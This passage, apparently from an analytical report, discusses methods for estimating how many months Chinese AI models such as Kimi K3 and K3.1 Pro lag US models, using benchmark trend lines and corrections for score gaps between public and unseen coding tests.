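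A trend line is better than individual release dates for converting small corrections into months of lag. K3's September score is 1.1 points above GPT-5.3 Codex's. A one-point correction would leave K3 between the same two US models, but a 1.2-point correction would put it between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, 5.3 to 7.1 months behind. On the trend line, either correction adds about a month.

### Updating the estimate for newer models

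A new US model raises the level that Chinese models have to reach next, but it doesn't change how far behind an existing Chinese model was at launch. That lag depends on when US models first reached the Chinese model's level, so the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 didn't change Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch lag of 52 days on the Progress Index. Refitting an index can change old lags, though, because new results can shift every model's score.

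A new Chinese model needs a new match and a new measurement of extra loss. K3.1 Pro stated hidden Terminal-Bench rules far more often than K3, so a correction based on K3 could be too small. A correction based on MiniMax M2.5 could be wrong in either direction, because it would apply one company's early-2026 results to another company's October model.

The US pace also needs updating. SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the leading models, so its rate of 0.11 a month can't be used to convert K3.1 Pro's extra loss into months of lag. An evaluator would need a harder public coding test and a matching unseen one, with scores on both for several US models from the months before September 2026. Until someone runs that comparison, any correction to K3.1 Pro's estimated lag of 52 days is provisional. Its lag of at least four and a half months on Surge's finance test suggests the true figure may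 be longer, but that result covers only finance work and can't replace the general estimate.
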